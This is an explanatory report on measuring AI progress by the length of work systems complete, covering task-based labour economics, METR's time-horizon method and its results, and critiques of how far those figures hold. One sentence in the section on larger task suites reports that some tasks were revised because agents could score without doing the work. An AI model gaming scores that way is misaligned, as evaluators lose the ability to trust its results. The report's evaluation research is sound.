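# Task, workflow and job: measuring AI progress by the length of work it can handle

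## Steps, tasks, workflows and jobs as units of work

One way to measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is by the largest piece of work a system can finish: a single task, a workflow of linked tasks, or a whole job. Forecasters like this measure because it bears on which work an employer could hand to a machine. It only works if people agree on what a piece of work is, but the terms come from several fields that use the same words differently.

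Four units are enough for most purposes. A step is the smallest action that someone can describe and hand over separately. A task is a bounded piece of work with a stated goal and a result that someone can judge. A workflow is a sequence of linked tasks that produces a result someone needs, and it often passes between people and systems. A job is a continuing set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer assigns to one worker.

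A hypothetical bookkeeper at a forty-person firm that sells kitchen equipment to restaurants receives an invoice from a haulier. She opens it, works out which account the cost belongs to, types in its code, enters the amount and the tax, and saves the record. Each of these actions is a step. Together they make up the task of coding the invoice, which takes her about five minutes. A colleague can check the result against the original invoice.

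At the end of the month she closes the accounts. She compares the firm's records with the bank's, asks the warehouse for a stock count, and waits for the sales manager to find out whether a customer will pay a disputed bill. She also prepares a trial balance, which lists every account's balance to check that total debits equal total credits. The finance manager reviews the result and sends two items back. This is a workflow. It spans four working days, and she cannot finish it alone.

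A job is a post that someone holds over time. For someone who has held an accounting post for six years, the job includes coding invoices and closing the books each month, but also dealing with a supplier who calls about a late payment, training a new clerk, and always watching for anything that looks wrong. Unlike coding an invoice or closing a month, a job has no point at which it is finished. Asking whether an AI system can "do" a job therefore means asking whether it could hold the post to an acceptable standard for some period, which the questioner has to choose.

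### Where the units come from

The idea that jobs are bundles of tasks comes from labour economics. An older approach grouped workers as low-skilled or high-skilled without looking at what they did. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked why firms that bought computers also hired more college graduates. They started by taking a "machine's-eye" view of work, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down, even if most adults could do it easily.

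Autor and colleagues gave bookkeepers as one example of workers whose calculating and coordinating tasks computers had already taken over. To test the idea more widely, they linked task ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government catalogue, to census and survey records of workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s onward, people did less routine work and more nonroutine analytic and interactive work, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The researchers estimated that task shifts could explain 60% of the relative rise in demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998, with almost half of that effect coming from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same. A bookkeeper in 1998 did different work from one in 1970, so the job title is hard to use as a fixed measure of work.

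The division of tasks into routine and nonroutine has become dated. The 2003 paper classed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque as nonroutine, but machine learning has since made inroads into work of that kind. The task has held up better as a unit of analysis. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) built on it with a model in which technology takes some tasks away from workers (displacement) and creates others in which workers have the advantage (reinstatement). They attributed the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In this model a job can lose some tasks and gain others, so a list of tasks describes the job only as it was when the list was compiled.

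### The usual list of tasks

Researchers who need such a list mostly use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, which succeeded the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The current release of O*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 entries, each tied to one occupation. An entry is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on importance; the rest are "supplemental". According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the database holds information from job holders and occupational experts for 912 occupations, and the August 2026 release updated the task ratings for 205 of them. Most of the ratings therefore predate that release.

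O*NET OnLine's entry for the invented bookkeeper's occupation, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, covers about 1.6 million US employees and lists 28 tasks, including coding documents, reconciling bank records and preparing trial balances. The list doesn't include closing the month. Several parts of that work appear as separate tasks, but the entry doesn't show which comes first or who is waiting for whom.

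The listed tasks also vary in scope. "Prepare trial balances of books" is a task in the sense defined above, since it has a goal and a result, but "Comply with federal, state, and company policies, procedures, and regulations" has no end or product and is closer to an ongoing responsibility. Each gets one line, so a simple count of tasks gives them equal weight. The task file also has no column for how long a task takes, and anyone who wants lengths or sequences has to get them elsewhere. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a GPT language model to generate the order in which each occupation's tasks occur.

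Demirer and colleagues also use "step" for what most economists call a task. They keep "task" for a block of consecutive steps that a firm chooses to combine and assign to a worker as a unit. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the fetching, analysis and drafting in one run, and the data scientist checks only the draft, those three steps become a single task and the data scientist has three tasks instead of five. Similarly, if software coded two hundred invoices overnight and the bookkeeper approved the batch in the morning, that would be one task, even though every invoice still had to be coded. The discussion of workflows covers the model built on this definition, in which firms let AI run through several steps before anyone checks.

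Definitions of "job" also vary. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey Collection Manual* (2020), a job means all the workers in an establishment who have the same or similar tasks, so three bookkeepers at one firm would share a single job. The individual post is called a "worker", or a "position" in older manuals. This report uses the International Labour Organization's definition, reproduced by the EU training agency Cedefop, which ties a job to one person's set of tasks and duties. Definitions alone do not settle the harder dispute over where one job ends and the next begins.

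### Length, links and responsibility

Units of work differ in how long they take a person, how many linked parts they have and how much responsibility comes with them. These can vary separately, so a single scale from small to large can't capture all three. In bookkeeping, all three are greater for the whole job than for one task. Coding an invoice is quick, self-contained and low in stakes, while the job is long and full of dependencies, and the bookkeeper answers for what goes wrong in it.

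Length here means the time a qualified person needs to do the work, not the time an AI system runs or the calendar time. The monthly close takes four working days, but the bookkeeper may spend only eleven hours on it and the rest of the time waiting or doing other things.

A single task can take longer than a whole workflow. Suppose the firm's records and the bank's differ by $1,140, and the bookkeeper spends two days alone going through the ledger until she finds a payment that someone entered twice. That is one task with one goal, and a colleague can confirm the answer in a minute. Changing a supplier's bank details is a workflow that may involve the bookkeeper, the supplier and a manager who has to approve the change, but it may take only fifteen minutes of work in total.

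Completing many short tasks does not show that a system can complete a long one. At five minutes each, coding 5,000 invoices a year takes about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. A system that can code one invoice reliably can probably code all 5,000, because each starts afresh and a mistake in one does little harm to the next. But that does not show it could manage a ten-week task, such as moving the firm's books to a new accounting system, where a careless choice about the structure of the accounts in the first week causes trouble in the ninth. Long tasks require the worker to keep track of a goal, remember earlier decisions and repair earlier errors.

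How long a piece of work takes and how many parts it has don't show how much responsibility it carries. Releasing the month's payments takes the bookkeeper two minutes, but if one of them is fraudulent, the firm loses the money and she has to explain why. O*NET OnLine records responsibility separately from the task list, under "work context", where 42% of respondents in her occupation reported that their decisions had "very important results" for co-workers or the company.

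### What AI can do and what firms have handed over

A further distinction is between what an AI system can do when someone sets it up properly and lets it try (capability) and what firms have actually given it to do (deployment). A system might be able to code invoices well while the kitchen-equipment firm still pays a person to do it, because its accounting software accepts no outside entries, the auditor wants a named human on each record, or the owner has never looked into it. Deployment alone also doesn't prove capability, since a firm may hand over its invoices and discover at the end of the year that one in twelve went to the wrong account.

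Much of the research on automation has measured something closer to capability than to deployment. Studies of exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up by some stated rule, usually start from ratings of what is technically possible. The research group Epoch AI reviewed attempts to predict automation and found that most approaches score tasks on whether AI could do them "in principle", leaving out cost, incentives, regulation and the reorganisation of work. Many also fail to separate three outcomes that would affect the bookkeeper very differently: AI does the whole task, AI makes her faster at it, or AI lets someone with less training do it instead. Demirer and colleagues do separate capability from deployment, taking exposure from human ratings of O*NET tasks and actual execution from the Economic Index of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude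 models. The index records how people use one company's products, so it covers only part of deployment.

Deployment also changes the work that the capability ratings described. Autor and colleagues pointed out that cash machines replaced many of a bank teller's functions without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation. Banks rearranged the transaction so that the machine did not need to do the task as the teller did it. *AI at work* (Nurski, 2024) argues more broadly that a task list is a sensible starting point but leaves out the jobs, processes and organisations that lie between a task and any effect on employment. A test on tasks as people now perform them can therefore overstate the usefulness of a system that no firm can fit into its processes, or understate the usefulness of one that would help once the process changed.

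### Why forecasters want a unit of work

The advantage of measuring by units of work is clearest in comparison with test scores, the usual alternative. Suppose a system gets 90% on an accounting exam. The score lets us compare it with other systems on the same exam, but we learn very little from it about what work a bookkeeper could stop doing. If the system also codes 90% of her 400 monthly invoices correctly, 40 are wrong, and nobody knows which. Someone has to do the verification, which means checking whether the work is good enough to use. How much the firm gains from the same 90% accuracy depends on how long checking takes and where the errors fall. If checking an invoice takes nearly as long as coding it, the firm saves almost nothing. If the errors are all on invoices from foreign suppliers, it can hand over the domestic ones immediately.

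Epoch AI wrote that forecasters would like to ask when AI will improve productivity by a given percentage on a given task, but in its review it found no method that could answer this. Most methods produced relative ratings of susceptibility, without dates. The estimates also varied widely with the unit of work. In 2013, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers which entire occupations a machine could take over and extrapolated from the answers. They estimated that roughly half of US employment was at high risk. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues looked at individual tasks instead and estimated 9% across the OECD countries. Some of the difference comes from the different populations studied, but Epoch AI reports that task-level studies typically found a much smaller share of employment at high risk.

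Measuring AI systems by the work they can do avoids some of this vagueness. An employer can compare a claim such as "It can finish tasks that take a bookkeeper an hour, four times out of five" with the work she needs done, and a forecaster can track it from one AI model to the next. The time horizon expresses this kind of claim as a number. It is the task length at which a statistical model predicts that an AI system will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. It measures length directly, but other measures are needed for how many people the work passes through and who is responsible for it.

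## Scoring an AI system by how long its tasks take people

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed rating an AI system by the longest time, t, that human experts can have for each task while the system still beats most of them on most tasks. If the system does this when the experts have a minute, but not when they have an hour, its rating is somewhere between the two. A single t can describe a system only if people do better against it as they get more time. That is plausible, since with more time they can plan, look things up and correct mistakes.

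Carrying this out literally would be expensive. Nobody has a list of all tasks, so nobody can determine what counts as "most" of them. A claim about most experts also requires many experts to attempt each task under several time limits, and a judge to compare the results. With 100 tasks, ten experts per task and five time limits, that comes to 5,000 human attempts.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites Ngo's proposal as earlier work but measures something narrower. The paper comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ngo's test compares the quality of results produced in a fixed time. METR instead sets a required result, times how long people take to reach it, and measures how often an AI system reaches it too. A system with a time horizon of one hour reaches the required standard about half the time on tasks that take people an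 hour, but it doesn't necessarily do better than people at anything.

Human time is an appealing measure because it puts very different tests on one scale. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, AI systems tend to master each new test soon after it appears, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. No single test is easy enough to register GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge a model that writes complex programs. But the time people take can be measured on both easy and hard tests. There is also reason to expect length itself to matter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, observes that agents (AI models set up to take many actions in a row with tools) seem to struggle more with stringing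 actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require.

### From a set of tasks to a length

METR began with 170 tasks from three suites. The shortest 66, which METR wrote itself and named Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), each take a person between one and thirty seconds. In one, a person picks which of four file names belongs to a shell script, which takes about three seconds. These are more steps than tasks in the sense used here, but METR could not have scored the oldest models without them, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything that takes a person over a minute.

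Another 97 tasks come mainly from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people from one minute to about thirty hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. A program scores every task automatically, and the instructions supply nearly everything the worker needs to know.

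Next, qualified people attempt the tasks while being timed, which produces the human baselines. For HCAST, METR used professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75.

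METR set task lengths differently for the other two suites. Its staff answered the SWAA questions in a web application that stopped the clock when they chose an answer. The RE-Bench experts had been trying for the best result they could get, so they had no finishing time to record. METR set the length of these tasks at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Altogether, the paper draws on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers had no usable baseline for 21 of the HCAST tasks and estimated their length themselves.

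The agents then attempt the same tasks. A program called a scaffold connects each model to its tools, lets it run commands and write code, and feeds the results back to it. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and recorded every attempt as a success or a failure, so partial progress usually earned no credit. They also gave less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. In a family of nine crossword tasks, for example, each would count one third as much as a task that stands alone.

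Plotted against the logarithm of human time, the average success rate of all the models falls in nearly a straight line, with an R² of about 0.83. In other words, differences in length account for about 83% of the variation in how often models succeed at a task. For each separate model, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which stays between 0% and 100%:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

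Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are to base 2, so the difference between them is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When t equals h, that difference is zero and the formula gives one half. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

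Kwa and colleagues adapted this from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so the result is in minutes. The logistic shape is a modelling choice, and an agent that failed at a constant rate per minute of work would produce a somewhat different curve.

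### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. People usually quote it as 4 hours and 50 minutes, as in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors. METR's 80% horizon for the same model was 27 minutes, and these two points are enough to recover the whole curve.

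The ratio of 289 to 27 is about 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. For the formula to give 80%, the exponential term has to equal one quarter, so β × 3.42 must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. That makes β about 0.41 (0.405 before rounding).

The formula gives about a 91% chance of success on a five-minute task, which is 5.85 doublings below the horizon, and about 71% on a one-hour task. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings above the horizon, and the chance is still about 33%, so the model can succeed at tasks longer than its horizon. With this slope, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third. The odds are even at 289 minutes and fall to two successes for every three failures, or a 40% chance, at nearly ten hours.

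Failures on short tasks may matter more to a user. The system fails about one in twelve five-minute tasks, even though its horizon is nearly five hours, so the horizon alone doesn't measure reliability on short work. This failure rate isn't an estimate for coding an invoice, since METR's suite contains no bookkeeping.

### Half the time or four times in five

For most of the period METR studied, the choice between 50% and 80% affected the level of the horizon but not how fast it grew. Among the models in the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes.

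The gap has since widened for some models. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled the 50% horizon but added only two minutes to the 80% horizon. How fast AI appeared to improve over those months therefore depends heavily on which horizon is used.

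The slope explains how both can be true. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.57 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for Claude Opus 4.5. The flatter the curve, the less a task's length predicts whether the model will succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 completes more of the long tasks but still fails some short ones. Three models are too few to establish a trend in the slope, especially since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to 21 hours.

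For an employer, the 80% horizon is more relevant, and even that may be too lenient if nobody checks the output. But higher reliability is hard to measure. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, a figure that depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

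### Larger suites for stronger models

A fitted horizon is less reliable when the suite has few tasks near that length. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the 50% point lies beyond the longest ones, and the data barely constrain the estimate. METR has therefore had to keep adding long tasks.

Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could get the points without doing the work. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute, which changed the scores only slightly.

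The additional long tasks reduced the uncertainty in the highest estimates. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the original suite to 2.3 times on TH1.1. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

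In November 2026 METR enlarged its task suite again, releasing TH2 alongside Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Others are more open-ended and require judgment, and the models did worse on these.

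### Horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table below gives 50% horizons for some leading models. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from METR's January 2026 release, and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The value for GPT-6 Astra deserves less confidence because it is a rounded figure that *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to The Information, a technology news outlet.

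| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2–8 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3–12 hours | TH1.1 |
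| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range | TH1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one work week | none reported | TH2 |

The same model can have a different horizon on a different task suite, which matters when comparing rows. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes on the original suite to 214 on TH1.1, while GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The change of tasks may also explain some of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the models above it in the table. Comparisons within TH1.1 are fairer, and there the horizon grew about ninetyfold in the 32 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

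Kwa and colleagues also labelled samples of failed runs to see what had improved between the earlier models. Of 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it, against about a quarter of GPT-4's. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because o1 succeeded at more of the easy tasks and so its failures were on harder ones. Still, the drop in repeated errors fits the idea that longer horizons come partly from recovering after mistakes, which one-step questions can't test.

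### How fast the horizon doubles

The doubling time comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. They were more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon. If the hour-long tasks in a suite are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together, so the line shifts up but its slope, and so the doubling time, stays the same.

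The period covered makes a large difference. An early analysis without the SWAA questions reached back only to 2023 and gave a doubling about every six months, but when the researchers restricted it to models from 2024 they got about three. Those short runs of data were too unstable to extend into the future, and this was one reason for writing the seconds-long tasks, which took the series back to 2019. METR's January 2026 estimates show the same sensitivity:

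| Models released | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with original-suite values for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year. At 131 days the factor is about 7, and at 89 days about 17. Two people who quote the 89-day and 196-day figures may be using the same measurements and still disagree by a factor of nearly five about a year's growth.

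Both suites show faster growth among recent models, so the new tasks don't fully explain the acceleration. But TH1.1 makes it look stronger, because it lowered the estimates for the oldest models re-tested and raised those for the newest, making the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It gave no interval for the period from 2024, which is the least certain of the three because it is the shortest.

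Faisal, again citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the November 2026 suite, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Earlier in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* had found the same rate in METR's data, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Faisal and Newsroom America both compare the new result with a four-month doubling time on the "original" chart, but the paper that introduced the chart gave seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 estimate for models from 2023 onward. The latest rate is therefore nearly twice as fast as the original paper's estimate, but only a little faster than the estimate for recent models.

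### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to a person's working time, not to how long an agent can run. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. An agent might also run all night and still fail a task that takes a person twenty minutes.

At its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its horizon on the original suite. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average may therefore be a poor guide for a user who gives an agent the same kind of work every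 week, because the agent might always succeed at that work or always fail.

METR doesn't count many short tasks, like the bookkeeper's 5,000 invoices, as one long task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

An agent's time horizon also may not hold for all work of the same length. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours from the written instructions. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily take over two hours of that person's day. Results on a company's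 own work can also be very different from results on METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, when the newest horizon on METR's suite was about a week.

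## How far the measured lengths can be trusted

The horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 depends partly on METR's choices about whom to time, what shape of curve to fit, which long tasks to include and what to count as a success. Other reasonable choices would have changed the figure, in some cases by a factor of two or more. Most would have shifted the figures for older and newer models together, so these choices affect the estimated hours more than the doubling time.

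### Whose time sets the length

METR times people who are new to the work. A contractor who has never seen a codebase can take several times as long to fix a bug in it as the programmer who maintains it, because the contractor first has to learn how the code fits together. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. A task measured at five hours might then take half an hour for the person who would normally do it.

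METR intends its task lengths to be the times newcomers would take, which seems fair because an agent also starts each task without knowing the project. But the contractors' slowness probably doesn't explain the whole difference between METR's tasks and real work, because Naam also finds gaps of more than thirtyfold between extrapolated 80% horizons and results on AI companies' own research tasks.

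Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to how METR found these people and how it paid them. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional contacts. In all, 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks. The 2025 paper used 286 successful attempts for its 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from three people in one social network to software engineers in general.

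He also points out that METR paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more, although it also paid bonuses for success and speed. Everyone who succeeded at a task received half the hourly rate times the average time people took, and the fastest person also received the full rate times that average. Suppose the rate is $80 and the average is four hours. Someone who finishes first in three hours earns $720, while someone who succeeds in six hours earns $640. People who expect to be fastest therefore have a reason to work quickly, but those who don't still earn another $80 for each additional hour. If many people worked slowly for this reason, METR's task lengths are too long, and so are the horizons.

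A reanalysis from November 2026 puts sizes on several of these errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, began with the fact that METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or from somebody's estimate. Carrying that uncertainty through the calculation widens the horizons' intervals by 14%, which is a modest change. (The author says that AI wrote nearly all of the code for the analysis.)

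Errors that all run in the same direction matter more. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than typical by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 hours 20 minutes to more than 12 hours.

Leaving out failed human attempts makes AI look weaker than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of slow working. If three people finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, METR records a two-hour task, although the fourth person's failure suggests that it is harder than that. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%, which would put Claude Opus 4.5's between 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 50 minutes.

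The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. It could change more if the errors grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR recorded, recent models' horizons would be longer than estimated, and the true growth would be faster. Testing this requires data on who attempted each task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

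People also fail at some tasks, so it isn't clear why an AI system should have to succeed half the time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with the longest tasks at which the AI system is still more reliable than METR's human baseliners. On this measure the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

That result should be read with caution, because the measure is the point where two falling curves cross, one for people and one for AI. When the curves have nearly the same slope, a tiny change in either one moves the crossing point a long way, so very fast growth can come from the similar slopes as well as from better AI. Also, a contractor who abandons a paid trial after an afternoon may be able to finish the same work in a job. METR has generally given its human success rates little emphasis.

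### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, so that going from three minutes to six adds as much difficulty as going from three hours to six. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

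They used a spline, a smooth curve built from several short pieces, which can bend wherever the data bend. In METR's formula the odds of success depend on the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian put a function f of that logarithm in its place:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, α is the ability of the AI system, and β is a slope that all the systems share. The function f can take almost any smooth shape as long as it never falls, so a longer task can't be rated easier than a shorter one. All 26 systems share the same f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line.

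The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take people 25 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them three. The time a task takes people predicts AI success well across the whole suite, but hardly at all within this range.

This means that tenfold gains in horizon can require different increases in ability. A system's horizon is the length t at which α equals β f(log₂ t), because the odds of success are even there. Where f is steep, a system needs a large increase in ability to double its horizon, but a small increase is enough to cross a stretch where f is flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

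The horizon grew ninetyfold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. It rose almost ninefold from 3.5 minutes to 30 minutes, and then almost elevenfold to 5 hours 20 minutes. Nearly half of the doublings therefore occurred below 30 minutes, where a doubling required the least improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian's second statistical model also allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, related tasks to be easy or hard together, and repeated runs to agree more often than independent runs would. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks near its horizon and always failed at others.

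The researchers compared the models by repeatedly fitting them to about four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Both new models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from GPT-4's era. The three fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch gives little reason to doubt the latest horizons.

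Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend either. When they plotted each system's estimated ability, α, instead of its horizon and rescaled the axis, the result nearly matched METR's chart (R² = 0.996). The chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks, even though the minutes and hours on its axis are somewhat misleading.

In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) had already agreed that a spline, which is a more flexible curve, would be better, and explained that it had wanted a method people could easily understand. It later tried fitting a separate spline to each AI system, but these predicted no better than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate splines probably failed because they didn't pool the evidence across systems.

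The same note describes a problem with the 80% horizon. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even if it is no worse at short tasks. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better than GPT-5 at 50% but hardly any better at 80%. Giving every system the same slope predicts unseen results better on 11 of Nguyen and Fithian's 12 measures, which suggests that some of the apparent differences in slope between models are noise. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

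METR also found a mistake in its curve fitting. As METR (2026) explains in a note on modelling assumptions, its program added a penalty that pulled the curve away from the best match to the results. The correction in March 2026 reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January values in the table above, including the one for Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

### Too few long tasks

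The intervals for the strongest models are wide for a simpler reason, which is that the suite contains only a few tasks these models fail. To calculate an interval, METR draws task families at random from its suite, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve to this sample and repeats the process many times. Some samples will contain hardly any of the tasks that the model fails, and these give a very long horizon.

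This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20. His colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

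More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. The hardest ones in the suite Lee described take about 30 hours. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts, which is about the usual number, would cost at least $32,000, not counting any that people abandon. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

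METR can estimate the lengths instead, as it already did for most of the tasks over eight hours in TH1.1. This adds tasks near the horizon and so narrows the reported interval, but it introduces an error that the interval doesn't include. If the estimators consistently think that long projects take half as long as they do, adding fifty more estimated tasks won't reveal the error.

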